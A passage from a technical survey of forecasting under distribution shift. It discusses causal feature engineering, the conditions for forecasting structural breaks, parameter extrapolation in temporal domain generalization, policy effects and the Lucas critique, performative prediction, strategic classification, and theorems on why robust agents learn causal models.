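The held-out groups are the closest match to a new environment, so this result is a reason not to expect pretraining to solve distribution shift. But the benchmark ranks models without measuring how much accuracy each one loses, so a model that ranks low on new groups may not have lost more than its rivals. The benchmark's preparation of grouped data also put TabPFN-2.6, a leading foundation model, at a disadvantage. The unfavourable findings are somewhat more credible because several of the researchers helped develop the foundation models in the test.

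### Building features with a causal graph

Causal information can also guide a model without excluding any inputs. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, do this for automated feature engineering, in which a program combines the original columns of a table into new ones, for example by taking a ratio or a logarithm. CAFE works in two stages:

1. Estimate a causal graph from the training data and sort the columns into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and all others.
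2. Let three learning agents choose a group of columns, an operation and, if needed, a second group to combine with the first. The agents earn a reward when the new columns improve predictions on validation data, and a larger one when those columns use likely causes.

Effects of the outcome fall into the third group, so CAFE can still use them. Keeping them available hedges against errors in the graph. Such errors are likely, because the basic method assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes.

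Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE on American census data under three shifts: from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. It kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance, did worse than the unprocessed columns in two of the three shifts. In a separate test with artificial shifts, CAFE lost about a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest non-causal programs. The artificial shifts left the mechanisms intact by design, which is the main condition under which causal features should do well.

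The census result is more informative because the mechanisms weren't held fixed by design. But the main comparison is between programs that build features, so it can't show that causes predict better than all the available inputs. GRFG's losses may come from building too many unstable combinations of columns, which a forecaster could avoid by using the original columns.

Malarkkan and colleagues isolated the contribution of the causal graph by replacing it with groups based on correlation. Performance fell by 8.0% on a dataset of white wines and by 3.0% on one of Boston house prices. However, they made this comparison on ordinary test data. Repeating it under the census shifts would show whether the graph also makes the features more stable.

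## Predicting the change before it arrives

A robust device can correct its forecasts only after one has gone wrong, and a causal predictor offers no protection when the mechanism that generates the outcome changes. A forecaster who foresees the change can avoid even the first error, but this requires either information about what causes the shift or a regular pattern in past changes that she can extrapolate. Economists have mostly looked for the causes, while machine learning researchers have mostly looked for a pattern.

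### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list what has to hold before anyone can forecast a break:

1. The break has causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has this information when she makes the forecast.
4. Her model correctly describes how the causes shift the outcome.
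5. She has a workable way to choose and estimate that model before the break.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, with a reliable measure of their uncertainty.

Their physical example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Built-up stress in the Earth's crust caused an undersea earthquake, which caused the tsunami. Later research found that this stress was measurable, but the earthquake failed the second condition because nobody had the relevant information at the time. Once the earthquake had struck, sensors could have given warning of the wave. The wave failed the third condition because the Indian Ocean, unlike the Pacific, had no such sensors in 2004.

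The financial crisis partly met some of the conditions. Risky mortgage lending and high leverage came before it, but the scale of banks' off-balance-sheet loans became known only later. Some of the damage also resulted from the decision to let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt after Bear Stearns had been merged into another bank. A forecaster with perfect financial data would still have had to predict that decision. Castle and colleagues admit they have no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break before it happened.

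### Separate information about shifts

The usual inputs to an economic model may contain nothing about the next break. Castle and colleagues therefore divide the forecaster's information into two sets. J contains the ordinary economic forces, which for money demand are incomes, prices and interest rates. K contains whatever shifts the relation between those forces and the outcome, such as a new law, a war or a new technology. The average outcome next period is then

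h₀(J) + h₁(K)

where h₀ stays the same over time and h₁ is zero except when a shift occurs.

The British banking law of 1984 belongs in K, and the interest rate on current accounts, which the law changed, belongs in J. A forecaster could have read the law but had no British data on how fast savers would respond to it. Hendry and Ericsson (1991) therefore used a learning curve that an earlier study had estimated for the United States. Evidence from a similar break elsewhere can thus help with the fourth condition when domestic data are lacking.

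K must be informative when the forecast is made. At that time, the forecaster can observe only part of K, so she needs the expected value of h₁ given that part. If this expected value is zero, K can explain the break afterwards but can't help forecast it.

The same difficulty arises when a variable x explains past breaks in y. If the mean of y shifted because the mean of x shifted, forecasting the next break in y requires forecasting the next break in x. Inflation models that included oil prices had this problem in the 1970s. If x affects y two quarters later, a forecaster can use observed values of x to predict a break in y up to two quarters ahead, but beyond that she has to forecast x.

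Thresholds are an exception, because an ordinary movement in x can cause a large break in y if it crosses one. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes depositors 96. If its assets lose 5% of their value, it is insolvent and closes. A fall of that size need not be unusual, and a forecaster who sees how small the margin is can raise her probability of a closure beforehand. Castle and colleagues suggest that Lehman may be an example.

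They also tested a threshold model on artificial data that followed a smoothed threshold rule. The breaks ranged from one to five standard deviations and occurred in 1% to 20% of periods. For forecasts made just before a break, the threshold model was considerably more accurate than an autoregression or the no-change forecast in the moderate cases, but the simpler models did better when breaks were large or frequent. Over ordinary stretches of data, the threshold model was at best about as accurate as the simpler models. The test also favored the threshold model, because it had the right form and its estimation started from the true parameter values.

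### Warning signs and false alarms

Leading indicators have a poor record as ordinary inputs to forecasting models, but Castle and colleagues think these indicators might do better in K, as signals that a shift is near.

Even a good signal will raise many false alarms if breaks are rare. Suppose that breaks occur in 5% of periods, and that an indicator gives an alarm before 80% of them and in 10% of the other periods. After an alarm, the probability of a break is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If a break raises the mean by 3 and the noise has variance 1, the forecaster's MSFE after an alarm depends on her response:

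| Response to an alarm | MSFE |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3.7 |
| Raise the forecast by 3 | 7.3 |
| Raise the forecast by 0.9, the expected shift | 2.9 |

Treating the indicator's alarm as certain is much worse than ignoring it. To find the right adjustment, the forecaster needs the indicator's false-alarm rate and the typical size of a break, and she can estimate these only from past breaks.

Other sources of early information have similar limits. Surveys of firms and consumers usually arrive too late to forecast a break, though they can help while it is under way. Using monthly instead of quarterly data doesn't reduce the error when the break hits, but it allows a faster response. Castle and colleagues cite a study in which internet search data markedly improved forecasts of swine flu cases. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, combine the views of many forecasters. But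 their prices move towards the right answer as the deadline approaches whether or not anyone foresaw it, so only the early prices are evidence of foresight.

### Modelling a break while it unfolds

A forecaster who missed the start of a break can still try to predict the rest of it. Castle and colleagues simulated an outcome that follows yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ for 94 periods. From period 95, another variable z, with a mean of 4, starts to affect it:

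yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The average outcome goes from 0 to 4, then 7.2 and 9.8, and eventually approaches 20. Only the effect of z on y changed, not z itself, so no amount of earlier data could have revealed the new coefficient.

Adding z to the model and re-estimating on all the data barely helped. The coefficient on z stayed near zero because the old observations outweighed the new ones, and the coefficient on past y rose towards one instead. Estimating z's effect from the new observations alone worked better after two or three periods. Intercept correction, which doesn't use z, was the most accurate feasible method until the sixth period. If all the noise terms have variance 1, its MSFE is 3.3, compared with 18.3 for the old model and 1 for a forecaster who knows the new coefficient.

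Knowing the date and shape of a break may not add much either. In the earlier example of a mean that rises quickly at first and then more slowly, a forecaster who knows the exact formula for the rise still has to estimate its size and speed. After one observation from the break, her MSFE equals that of intercept correction. She gains an advantage once she has enough observations to estimate both size and speed.

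### Continuing the path of the parameters

Temporal domain generalization trains a model on past periods so that it works in future periods it has not seen. Ordinary domain generalization treats the training environments as an unordered set, but here their order matters because the best-fitting model may have been changing in a consistent direction. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) state the usual assumption that the distribution shifts smoothly, with moderate changes between neighbouring periods. The field therefore mostly studies drift, and a sudden break violates its main assumption.

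The simplest method is parameter extrapolation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, θ, after training on one period. The next checkpoint is estimated as the current one plus a step times the recent change:

θ̃ₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

Setting α = 0 gives the latest model. Setting α = 1 repeats the last change in full, as differencing does for a trending series, but in the parameters instead of the outcome.

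Extrapolation also amplifies estimation error. Suppose a coefficient drifts by g each period, and each period's estimate has an independent error with variance s². The latest estimate lags by g, so its expected squared error is g² + s². A full step removes the lag, but the forecast is then 2θₜ − θₜ₋₁, whose squared error is 4s² + s² = 5s². The full step is therefore better only if the drift per period is more than twice the standard error. The best step is

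α = (g² − s²)/(g² + 2s²)

which is negative when g is smaller than s. In that case, the forecaster should move back towards the older checkpoint, because averaging out the noise matters more than following the drift.

Extrapolating parameters is harder with neural networks because two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, for instance if their hidden units are in a different order. In that case, the difference between their parameters gives no information about how the world changed. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) demonstrated this in *Temporal Generalization* with artificial data whose true coefficients followed a smooth cubic curve. Extrapolation worked for a linear regression but not for a small neural network fitted to the same data. Starting each period's training from the previous checkpoint keeps successive networks more comparable.

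A causal model offers more interpretable parameters to forecast. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery and Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments with State-Space Models*, let each causal coefficient b follow its own autoregression:

bₜ = a₀ + a₁bₜ₋₁ + noise

Some researchers argue that causal mechanisms change independently of each other, so a forecaster can track the few that are changing and leave the rest alone. A changing coefficient can be forecast as a₀ plus a₁ times its current value. If a₀ is 0.2, a₁ is 0.8 and the coefficient is now 1.5, the forecast for next period is 1.4. This equation pulls each coefficient back towards a long-run mean, here 1. If that mean shifts, forecasts of the coefficient will have the same persistent bias as an equilibrium-correction model's forecasts of an outcome.

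### Learning from artificial histories of change

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, train a network on many invented examples of changing systems, so that it can recognise similar changes in a real table. They build on TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. The method works as follows:

1. Generate a random structural causal model, and pick some of its variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
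2. Choose a small number of its causal links to change over time.
3. Generate a second random causal model that takes the date as input and computes how much each chosen link changes.
4. Produce data for a series of periods from the first model, with its links altered as the second one dictates.
5. Give a transformer the labelled data from the earlier periods and train it to predict outcomes in the later ones.
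6. Repeat this for about 30 million artificial datasets, then apply the finished network to real tables without further training.

The inputs, the outcome and the changing links have random positions in the graph, so the artificial data include covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. In Bayesian terms, the datasets act as a prior over how mechanisms change, and the network approximates the forecast that this prior implies. As with any prior on breaks, the benefit depends on whether real changes resemble those in the artificial data, and Helli and colleagues acknowledge that some may not.

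On 18 small datasets, the network's accuracy in later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. The baselines included boosted trees and the original TabPFN, in versions with and without the period as an input. The table separates the eight datasets classed as synthetic from the ten classed as real. Lower calibration error in the table is better.

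| Later periods | Synthetic: best baseline | Synthetic: new method | Real: best baseline | Real: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

About three-quarters of the gain in accuracy comes from the synthetic datasets. On real data, the new method ranks cases barely better than the original TabPFN, but its probabilities are better calibrated. On one synthetic dataset, the new method moved its decision boundary in the right direction for three unseen periods and became less confident the further ahead it predicted, while the original TabPFN largely kept its old boundary.

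*NOMADD* (2026) uses the method's own 18 benchmark datasets and still calls the method the published state of the art, though it counts 15 of the datasets as real and only 3 as synthetic. Broader evidence on tables that change over time is less encouraging for foundation models. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that most tabular methods get worse under temporal shift. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which describes a newer general-purpose model in the same family, finds that tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still lead when the test data come from later dates, though its own model matches the best baselines on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. These results show how strong a conventional baseline can be, but they don't measure what training on changing causal models adds.

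### The latest model as a baseline

Madaan and colleagues asked whether any method that uses only past checkpoints can reliably beat the most recent one. Their tasks and models were:

- Language modelling and summarization of news, month by month from 2012 to 2016, with T5 language models of 70 million and 770 million parameters.
- Classifying news headlines and the titles of scientific papers, with the language model DistilBERT.
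- Predicting gender from American yearbook photos and land use from satellite images, with image networks.

They updated each model in sequence and tested it on the following 12 months for news, or the following 3 to 10 years for the other tasks. They set the extrapolation step to the value that would have worked best one period earlier, so the choice used no future data. The table shows average accuracy in future periods.

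| Method | Yearbook photos | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% |
| Latest model, parameters scaled down | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of past checkpoints | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% |
| Parameter extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% |
| Training on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% |

For satellite images, training on all past data did slightly better than the latest model (32.8% against 32.3%). Extrapolation again did much worse, although its reported average is lower than its reported worst case, so at least one of those figures is doubtful. News summarization over two years was scored by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The smaller T5 model had a perplexity of 7.58 with its latest parameters and 9.27 with extrapolated ones. Shrinking all the parameters by about 4% improved it only slightly,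 to 7.56.

Madaan and colleagues then chose the extrapolation step using future data, which a forecaster would not have. The best step on news summarization was often below one and sometimes negative. The formula for α predicts such steps when noise in the checkpoints is large relative to the drift. They would also occur if changes in news language tended to reverse from one month to the next.

Forecasting with the latest model assumes that its parameters will stay the same, just as a no-change forecast assumes that the outcome will. If the parameters follow a random walk, no forecast of them beats their current values. Adding the last change to the current values would double the error variance, because the error would include both the last change, which does not help predict the next one, and the next change itself.

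Of the two baselines, only the latest model uses new inputs, so if X moves and the mechanism stays the same, its prediction moves with X. But it needs enough recent labelled cases to retrain, while the no-change forecast needs only one recent outcome.

Madaan and colleagues didn't test extrapolation methods that train a second network to predict the first one's parameters. They judged that these methods require too much computation for large models and more time periods than most datasets contain.

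### Success on rotating data

Two methods from 2026 do learn a path for the parameters. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, reduce the cost by keeping most of a model fixed. Their method, LoTiC, writes the update to each weight matrix as

ΔW(t) = B F(t) A

A and B are the same in every period, and only the small matrix F changes. By default, F(t) = exp(tM), where the model learns the matrix M. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the parameters and describes their path as a sum of components that oscillate, grow or decay. It continues the persistent components into the future and holds the short-lived ones at their last value.

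LoTiC does very well when the data rotate. In Cai and colleagues' version of a standard test, two interlocking crescents of points turn by 18° each period. A model is given data from 15 periods and has to classify points in the next five. With DistilBERT, LoTiC had an error rate of 0.6%, compared with 12.7% for a model trained only on the last of the 15 periods. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, its error rate was 0.9%.

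The benchmark is ideal for extrapolation because its rotation is built to continue at a constant speed, without stopping or reversing. A method that estimates the speed as 17° per period instead of 18° is off by only 5° after five periods, while the latest model is off by 90°. If the rotation stopped when training ended, the latest model would be exactly right, and a method that had learned the correct speed would be off by 90° after five periods.

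The table compares the error rates of both methods with those of a model updated in sequence, which is the closest match to Madaan and colleagues' latest model.

| Data | Method | Updated in sequence | With a learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents | FreKoo++ | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Rotating digits | FreKoo++ | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Popularity of online news | FreKoo++ | 34.0% | 31.1% |
| Electricity market | FreKoo++ | 27.3% | 10.1% |
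| Yearbook photos | FreKoo++ | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Yearbook photos | LoTiC | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Headlines, DistilBERT | LoTiC | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Paper titles, DistilBERT | LoTiC | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Paper titles, LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | LoTiC | 41.8% | 42.6% |

Some of the gains on real data are large. The electricity market has strong daily and seasonal cycles, so its next change is easier to predict from its past than a change in news headlines is. Other extrapolation methods did worse than ordinary training on all past periods, which ignores time. On the news-popularity data, an older method called DRAIN had an error of 38.3%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary training.

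These results don't directly contradict those of Madaan and colleagues, because the baselines differ so much. On yearbook photos, the sequentially updated model had an error of about 7.4% in their study, 11.0% in Yu and colleagues' and 11.7% in Cai and colleagues'. The studies also used different networks and time horizons. Cai and colleagues trained on photos up to 1969 and tested on later ones up to 2013, whereas Madaan and colleagues kept updating the model and tested each version on the following ten years. A steady trend in hairstyles and clothing adds up over four decades, so extrapolation is more valuable when the gap is long. A forecaster who can collect new labels every year or two would rarely face such a gap.

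It is also unclear how much of LoTiC's gain on real data comes from predicting change. LoTiC learns from all past periods together, so it may estimate the shared parts of the model better than sequential updating does. On the yearbook photos, two other ways of modelling F's path had errors of 11.5% and 12.9%, about the same as or worse than the sequentially updated model's. A version with F held at its last training value would separate the effect of better estimation from that of extrapolation, but the published ablations don't include one.

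Liu and colleagues use a forecast of the path more cautiously. They train one "expert" model for each past period, forecast where the next period will lie in a low-dimensional space, and average the experts, giving more weight to those nearest that point. The result always lies between past models, so a bad forecast can only weight them badly. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.1% on headlines, from 59.8% to 62.5% on satellite images, and from 88.5% to 96.0% on yearbook photos. When Cai and colleagues ran it on headlines with DistilBERT, its error was slightly higher than that of ordinary training, 30.1% against 29.2%.

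## When forecasts guide decisions or alter behaviour

Some changes are known in advance because someone has decided to make them. When a finance minister announces an income tax cut, the forecaster knows its date and size but still has to estimate its effect. The rule that forecasts best may not help estimate that effect.

### Forecasts and policy effects

Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, distinguish a structural break that has already happened from a "regime shift", a change in how the government sets its policy variables. The "same as last period" rule can recover from a break, but it contains no policy variables, so it implies that no policy has any effect. If a minister responded to its forecast with a major tax cut, the forecast would not change.

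A causal model that forecasts badly may still estimate policy effects well. For example, a model of the tax and benefit system can show accurately how a new tax rate changes revenue, yet forecast revenue badly because it missed a fall in total spending. Hendry and Mizon therefore propose adding the causal model's estimate of the policy effect to a robust forecast:

combined forecast = robust forecast + (causal forecast with the policy − causal forecast without it)

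If the causal model has the wrong level, both of its forecasts contain the same error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose spending grew by 2% a year until a break lowered growth to −1%. The causal model does not capture the break and forecasts 2% growth without a tax cut and 3.5% with one. The combined forecast is −1 + (3.5 − 2) = 0.5%. The table shows the average error, outcome minus forecast, in percentage points.

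| True effect of the tax cut | No change | Causal model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Adding the estimated effect reduces the bias if the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true effect. The combined forecast still has the high error variance of the robust forecast.

Hendry and Mizon added a causal model's estimate of a policy's effect to a robust rule's forecasts of British consumer spending in the mid-1970s. They assumed that a model that included inflation was correct and used it to simulate a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5%. The causal model omitted inflation and had failed after the oil crisis. Over the first four quarters, adding its estimate of the tax cut's effect changed the robust rule's average error from 2.27 to −0.10 percentage points and reduced its mean squared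 error from 6.8 to 0.8.

Over eight quarters, the mean squared error rose from 3.7 to 4.7. The simulated tax cut had raised annual spending growth by 2.2 points on average, but the correction added 3.1 points. The robust forecasts had also been 0.75 points too high before the tax cut, and this error offset part of the tax cut's effect, which they left out. Hendry and Mizon claim only that the combination can work, and the test shows no more than that because it uses a single starting date and a simulated policy.

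### The Lucas critique

The correction assumes that people will respond to the new policy as they did to earlier ones. In what is now called the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that they may not, because their behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, and a new policy changes those expectations. Suppose households spend 20% of a temporary tax cut but 80% of a permanent one. A model fitted to years of temporary cuts would predict that a permanent cut of £100 raises spending by £20, but households would actually spend £80.

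That estimate is still better than assuming no effect. The opposite mistake, predicting £80 for a temporary cut, is worse than ignoring the policy. Hendry and Mizon call their conclusion almost the opposite of the Lucas critique, because forecasts often fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. A forecast failure therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong about policy.

Economists can check whether a relation survived earlier policy changes. A policy variable is super exogenous for an equation if economists can estimate the equation's coefficients without modelling how the government sets policy, and if those coefficients stay the same when it starts setting policy differently. Engle and Hendry developed a test for this in 1993. In outline:

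1. Model the policy variable, such as the interest rate, and find the dates when its mean or variance shifted.
2. Add indicators for these shifts to the outcome's equation, which already contains the policy variable.
3. Test whether the indicators help to explain the outcome. If they do, the relation changed when policy changed, and the variable is not super exogenous.

This is close to the invariance test of Peters and colleagues, with policy regimes as the environments. It is uninformative if policy has never changed much, and a relation that held through small changes in interest rates may not hold after a switch to a new currency.

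### Accurate forecasts and wrong interventions

Even a model with the right inputs and no hidden causes can forecast well but mispredict the effects of interventions. In *Causal Forecasting*, Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2021) compare two errors for autoregressive models. The statistical error is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) when no one intervenes on the series. The causal error is the MSFE when someone sets one of the past values at random, with its usual spread.

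Suppose that a series with variance 1 follows yₜ = 0.98yₜ₋₁ + εₜ. A second model splits the weight and forecasts 0.48yₜ₋₁ + 0.50yₜ₋₂.

| Model | Statistical error | Causal error, latest value set at random |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Split weight | 0.050 | 0.540 |

The last two values are usually almost equal, so it hardly matters which one the model uses until someone sets the latest value independently, when it matters a great deal. Least squares would find the true coefficients with enough data, but samples are often small. Vankadara and colleagues simulated thousands of series with 100 training observations each, and the causal error was often several times the statistical error.

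The gap can grow without limit as a series becomes more persistent. Predicting last period's value also works best on persistent series, so accurate forecasts of them are weak evidence that a model with several lags has the right causal coefficients. A model with one lag avoids the problem if the true process also has only one.

The true outcome of an intervention is unknown in real data, so Vankadara and colleagues tested neural forecasters by training each network twice, replacing the last observed value and measuring how far the two copies' forecasts differed. Copies of WaveNet, a convolutional network, disagreed about ten times as much when the replacement came from another series as they did for other replacements. Copies of a Transformer disagreed only slightly more than they did on ordinary data. Disagreement shows that at least one copy is wrong, but the test can miss errors that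 both copies share.

### Models that change their own data

A forecast can change behaviour even if no policy changes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would affect the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why for forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast would come true if published.

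Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ* produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

Retraining on those data gives θ* again, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining.

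In their credit example, a bank charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 10%, it observes 15%. It then retrains, predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. With further retraining, its predictions approach 20%. A forecast of 20% is correct, and retraining no longer changes it, but the forecast itself causes half of the defaults.

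A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one. Here the mean squared error is 0.10 + 0.3 × the predicted rate, which is 0.16 for the stable forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of zero. The zero forecast is biased, since 10% of borrowers still default, but it lowers the default rate and so makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning. Accuracy is therefore a poor objective for the bank, which would lose money if it acted on the zero forecast and charged nothing for risk.

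Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably curved. In the loan example, the feedback coefficient must be below 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge under stronger feedback too. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, each new prediction is the observed rate divided by 1 + δ. For δ = 1, the loan forecasts settle at 6.7%. If the feedback is the same for everyone, these forecasts rank applicants correctly by their underlying risk, but they are too low, since the default rate would be 13.3% with this model in use and 10% without any feedback.

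Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. The bank's predictions of 10%, 15% and 17.5% rise by 5 points and then by 2.5. The feedback coefficient is therefore 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the underlying default rate is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 10%. A structural break can make these estimates wrong. If the underlying rate rose to 12% before the last retraining, the third prediction would be 19.5%, and the bank would infer a coefficient of 0.9 and an underlying rate of 6%.

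Later work drops the requirement that the data respond weakly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online learning methods reach stability however the data respond, provided that their average regret, the excess loss compared with the best fixed model, shrinks to zero. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a mixture of models can be stable in this setting, with the forecaster drawing one model at random before making a prediction.

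### Credit scores that applicants can change

Applicants can also respond to a credit score by changing its inputs. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study a loan model in which income affects repayment but education doesn't. Education predicts repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic background. If the bank rewards education, an applicant can take a course and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If it rewards income, an applicant who finds better-paid work also becomes more likely to repay.

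They prove that a classifier based only on causes can classify everyone correctly once applicants have adapted. Suppose that people with family support repay if they earn at least £2,000 a month, and people without it repay if they earn at least £4,000. The bank can't observe family support, so it approves only those who earn £4,000 or more. If applicants will raise their income by up to £2,000 to get a loan, everyone between the two thresholds moves up to £4,000 and repays. The people it still rejects earn less than £2,000 and would have defaulted. If applicants would raise their income by at most £1,000, the bank would wrongly reject people with family support who earn between £2,000 and £3,000.

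The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The causes and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome, and improving a cause never makes the outcome worse.
- A limited improvement in the causes is enough to guarantee a good outcome for anyone whose outcome was uncertain.
- Applicants know the rule, and approval is worth enough to them to make that improvement.

The improvement also has to be real. An applicant who overstates her income on a form changes the bank's record of this cause, but her actual income stays the same.

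If repayment is partly random, the bank can't avoid all errors. Góis and colleagues then consider classifiers trained before applicants adapt and score them by cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit for confident mistakes. They prove that the causal classifier's loss has an upper bound and that the all-features classifier's does not. The bound is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the hidden factor plus the entropy of the outcome given the inputs. If the hidden factor and the outcome each have two possible values, the bound can be as high as 1.39, whereas predicting 50% for everyone always gives a loss of 0.69. The bound may therefore offer little protection in practice.

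Their causal graph also has no arrow from background to income, although background surely affects what people earn. If the graph included that arrow, income would partly be a proxy for background. An applicant who raised her income to get a loan would then be a worse risk than others with the same income, and the causal classifier would lose accuracy too.

Applicants may lose when a bank starts to anticipate their responses, because it then approves fewer of them. Góis and colleagues show that applicants can still gain in the long run if defaulting is costly enough for them, since the new rule leads some to improve their finances instead of their scores. The evidence comes from simulated responses, in which the best classifier gave less weight to the proxy as applicants became willing to do more to get approved. Nastl and Hardt's comparisons, in which all-features predictors did best, don't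 test this, because nobody was responding to the models.

### What an adaptable agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent here is any system that chooses a decision to maximise expected utility. Forecasting counts, with the forecast as the decision and its accuracy as the utility. Regret in this setting is the difference between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable. The theorem has four main premises:

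- The agent knows which shift has occurred and can change its decisions in response, without seeing new outcomes.
- Its regret is low for every "local" intervention on any variable in the environment, and for random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or transforms it, for example by adding a constant, without regard to the other variables.
- The best decision depends on the distribution, so some shifts require a different decision.
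- The decision affects the utility but not the environment.

Under these premises, an observer who knows the utility function can work out the causal graph and probabilities from the agent's decisions, except in finely tuned cases. The reconstruction covers every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, and it is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

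The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of illness is above 50%. She learns that a share p of a town drank from a contaminated well and that everyone else got a vaccine that rules out the illness, but she can't tell who is in which group. If she starts treating people when p passes 62.5%, she is acting as if the water sickens 80% of those who drink it, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If her decisions are optimal, 80% is the true effect.

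The last premise excludes most robots and policymakers, because their actions change their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result for agents that affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

The theorem is compatible with the success of non-causal forecasts. A no-change forecast adjusts only after an outcome has reflected the break, whereas the theorem's agent has to adjust without seeing such an outcome. A forecast can also beat a causal model without having low regret. After the shift in Y's intercept in the X, Y, W system, the no-change forecast beat the uncorrected causal predictor, but its MSFE was 4. A forecaster who knew the system and the shift would add 1.5 to the all-features forecast and have an MSFE of 0.5.

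That forecaster has a causal model, but her predictor is not causal because it includes W, an effect of Y. If she learned that W's link to Y had reversed, she would switch to (X − W)/2. The theorem is therefore a reason to learn how the variables affect each other, but not a reason to discard effects and proxies.

The theorem's second premise is very strong, since it covers interventions on variables the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce an agent that meets the premise, and no method can produce one from training data that don't identify the causal structure.

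In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what an agent needs to know to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. They prove that an agent must have learned to predict how its actions change the environment if it reliably achieves goals that take several steps, but not if it pursues only immediate results. Making these predictions requires less causal knowledge than adapting to shifts. An agent can predict the next values of two variables without knowing which affects the other, but it would need to know this if someone intervened on one of them.

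## Where the econometric results stop applying to machine learning

Hendry and Clements had in mind a forecaster who repeatedly predicts the same few quantities and soon learns how each forecast turned out. A model that reads chest X-rays makes thousands of predictions about different people, and most of them may never be checked. The econometric case for robust forecasts has five premises that such uses can violate.

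| Premise | What the argument uses it for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive promptly | The latest error reflects the current regime | Loans that take years to default |
| Breaks move means | One added constant repairs every forecast | Classification, where the right adjustment differs between cases |
| The data form one ordered series | Successive errors share the same bias | A model that serves many sites at once |
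| The model has a few named variables and a long-run mean | Economists can trace biased forecasts to a shifted mean | Deep networks |
| Updating is cheap and harmless | The forecaster can re-estimate whenever new data arrive | Large language models |

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Robust devices need recent outcomes. In the earlier example of a mean that jumps by 3, repeating the last value had an expected squared error of 11 in the first period after the jump and 2 from then on. If outcomes arrive 12 periods late, the error stays at 11 for 13 periods, and keeping the old mean would be more accurate during that time.

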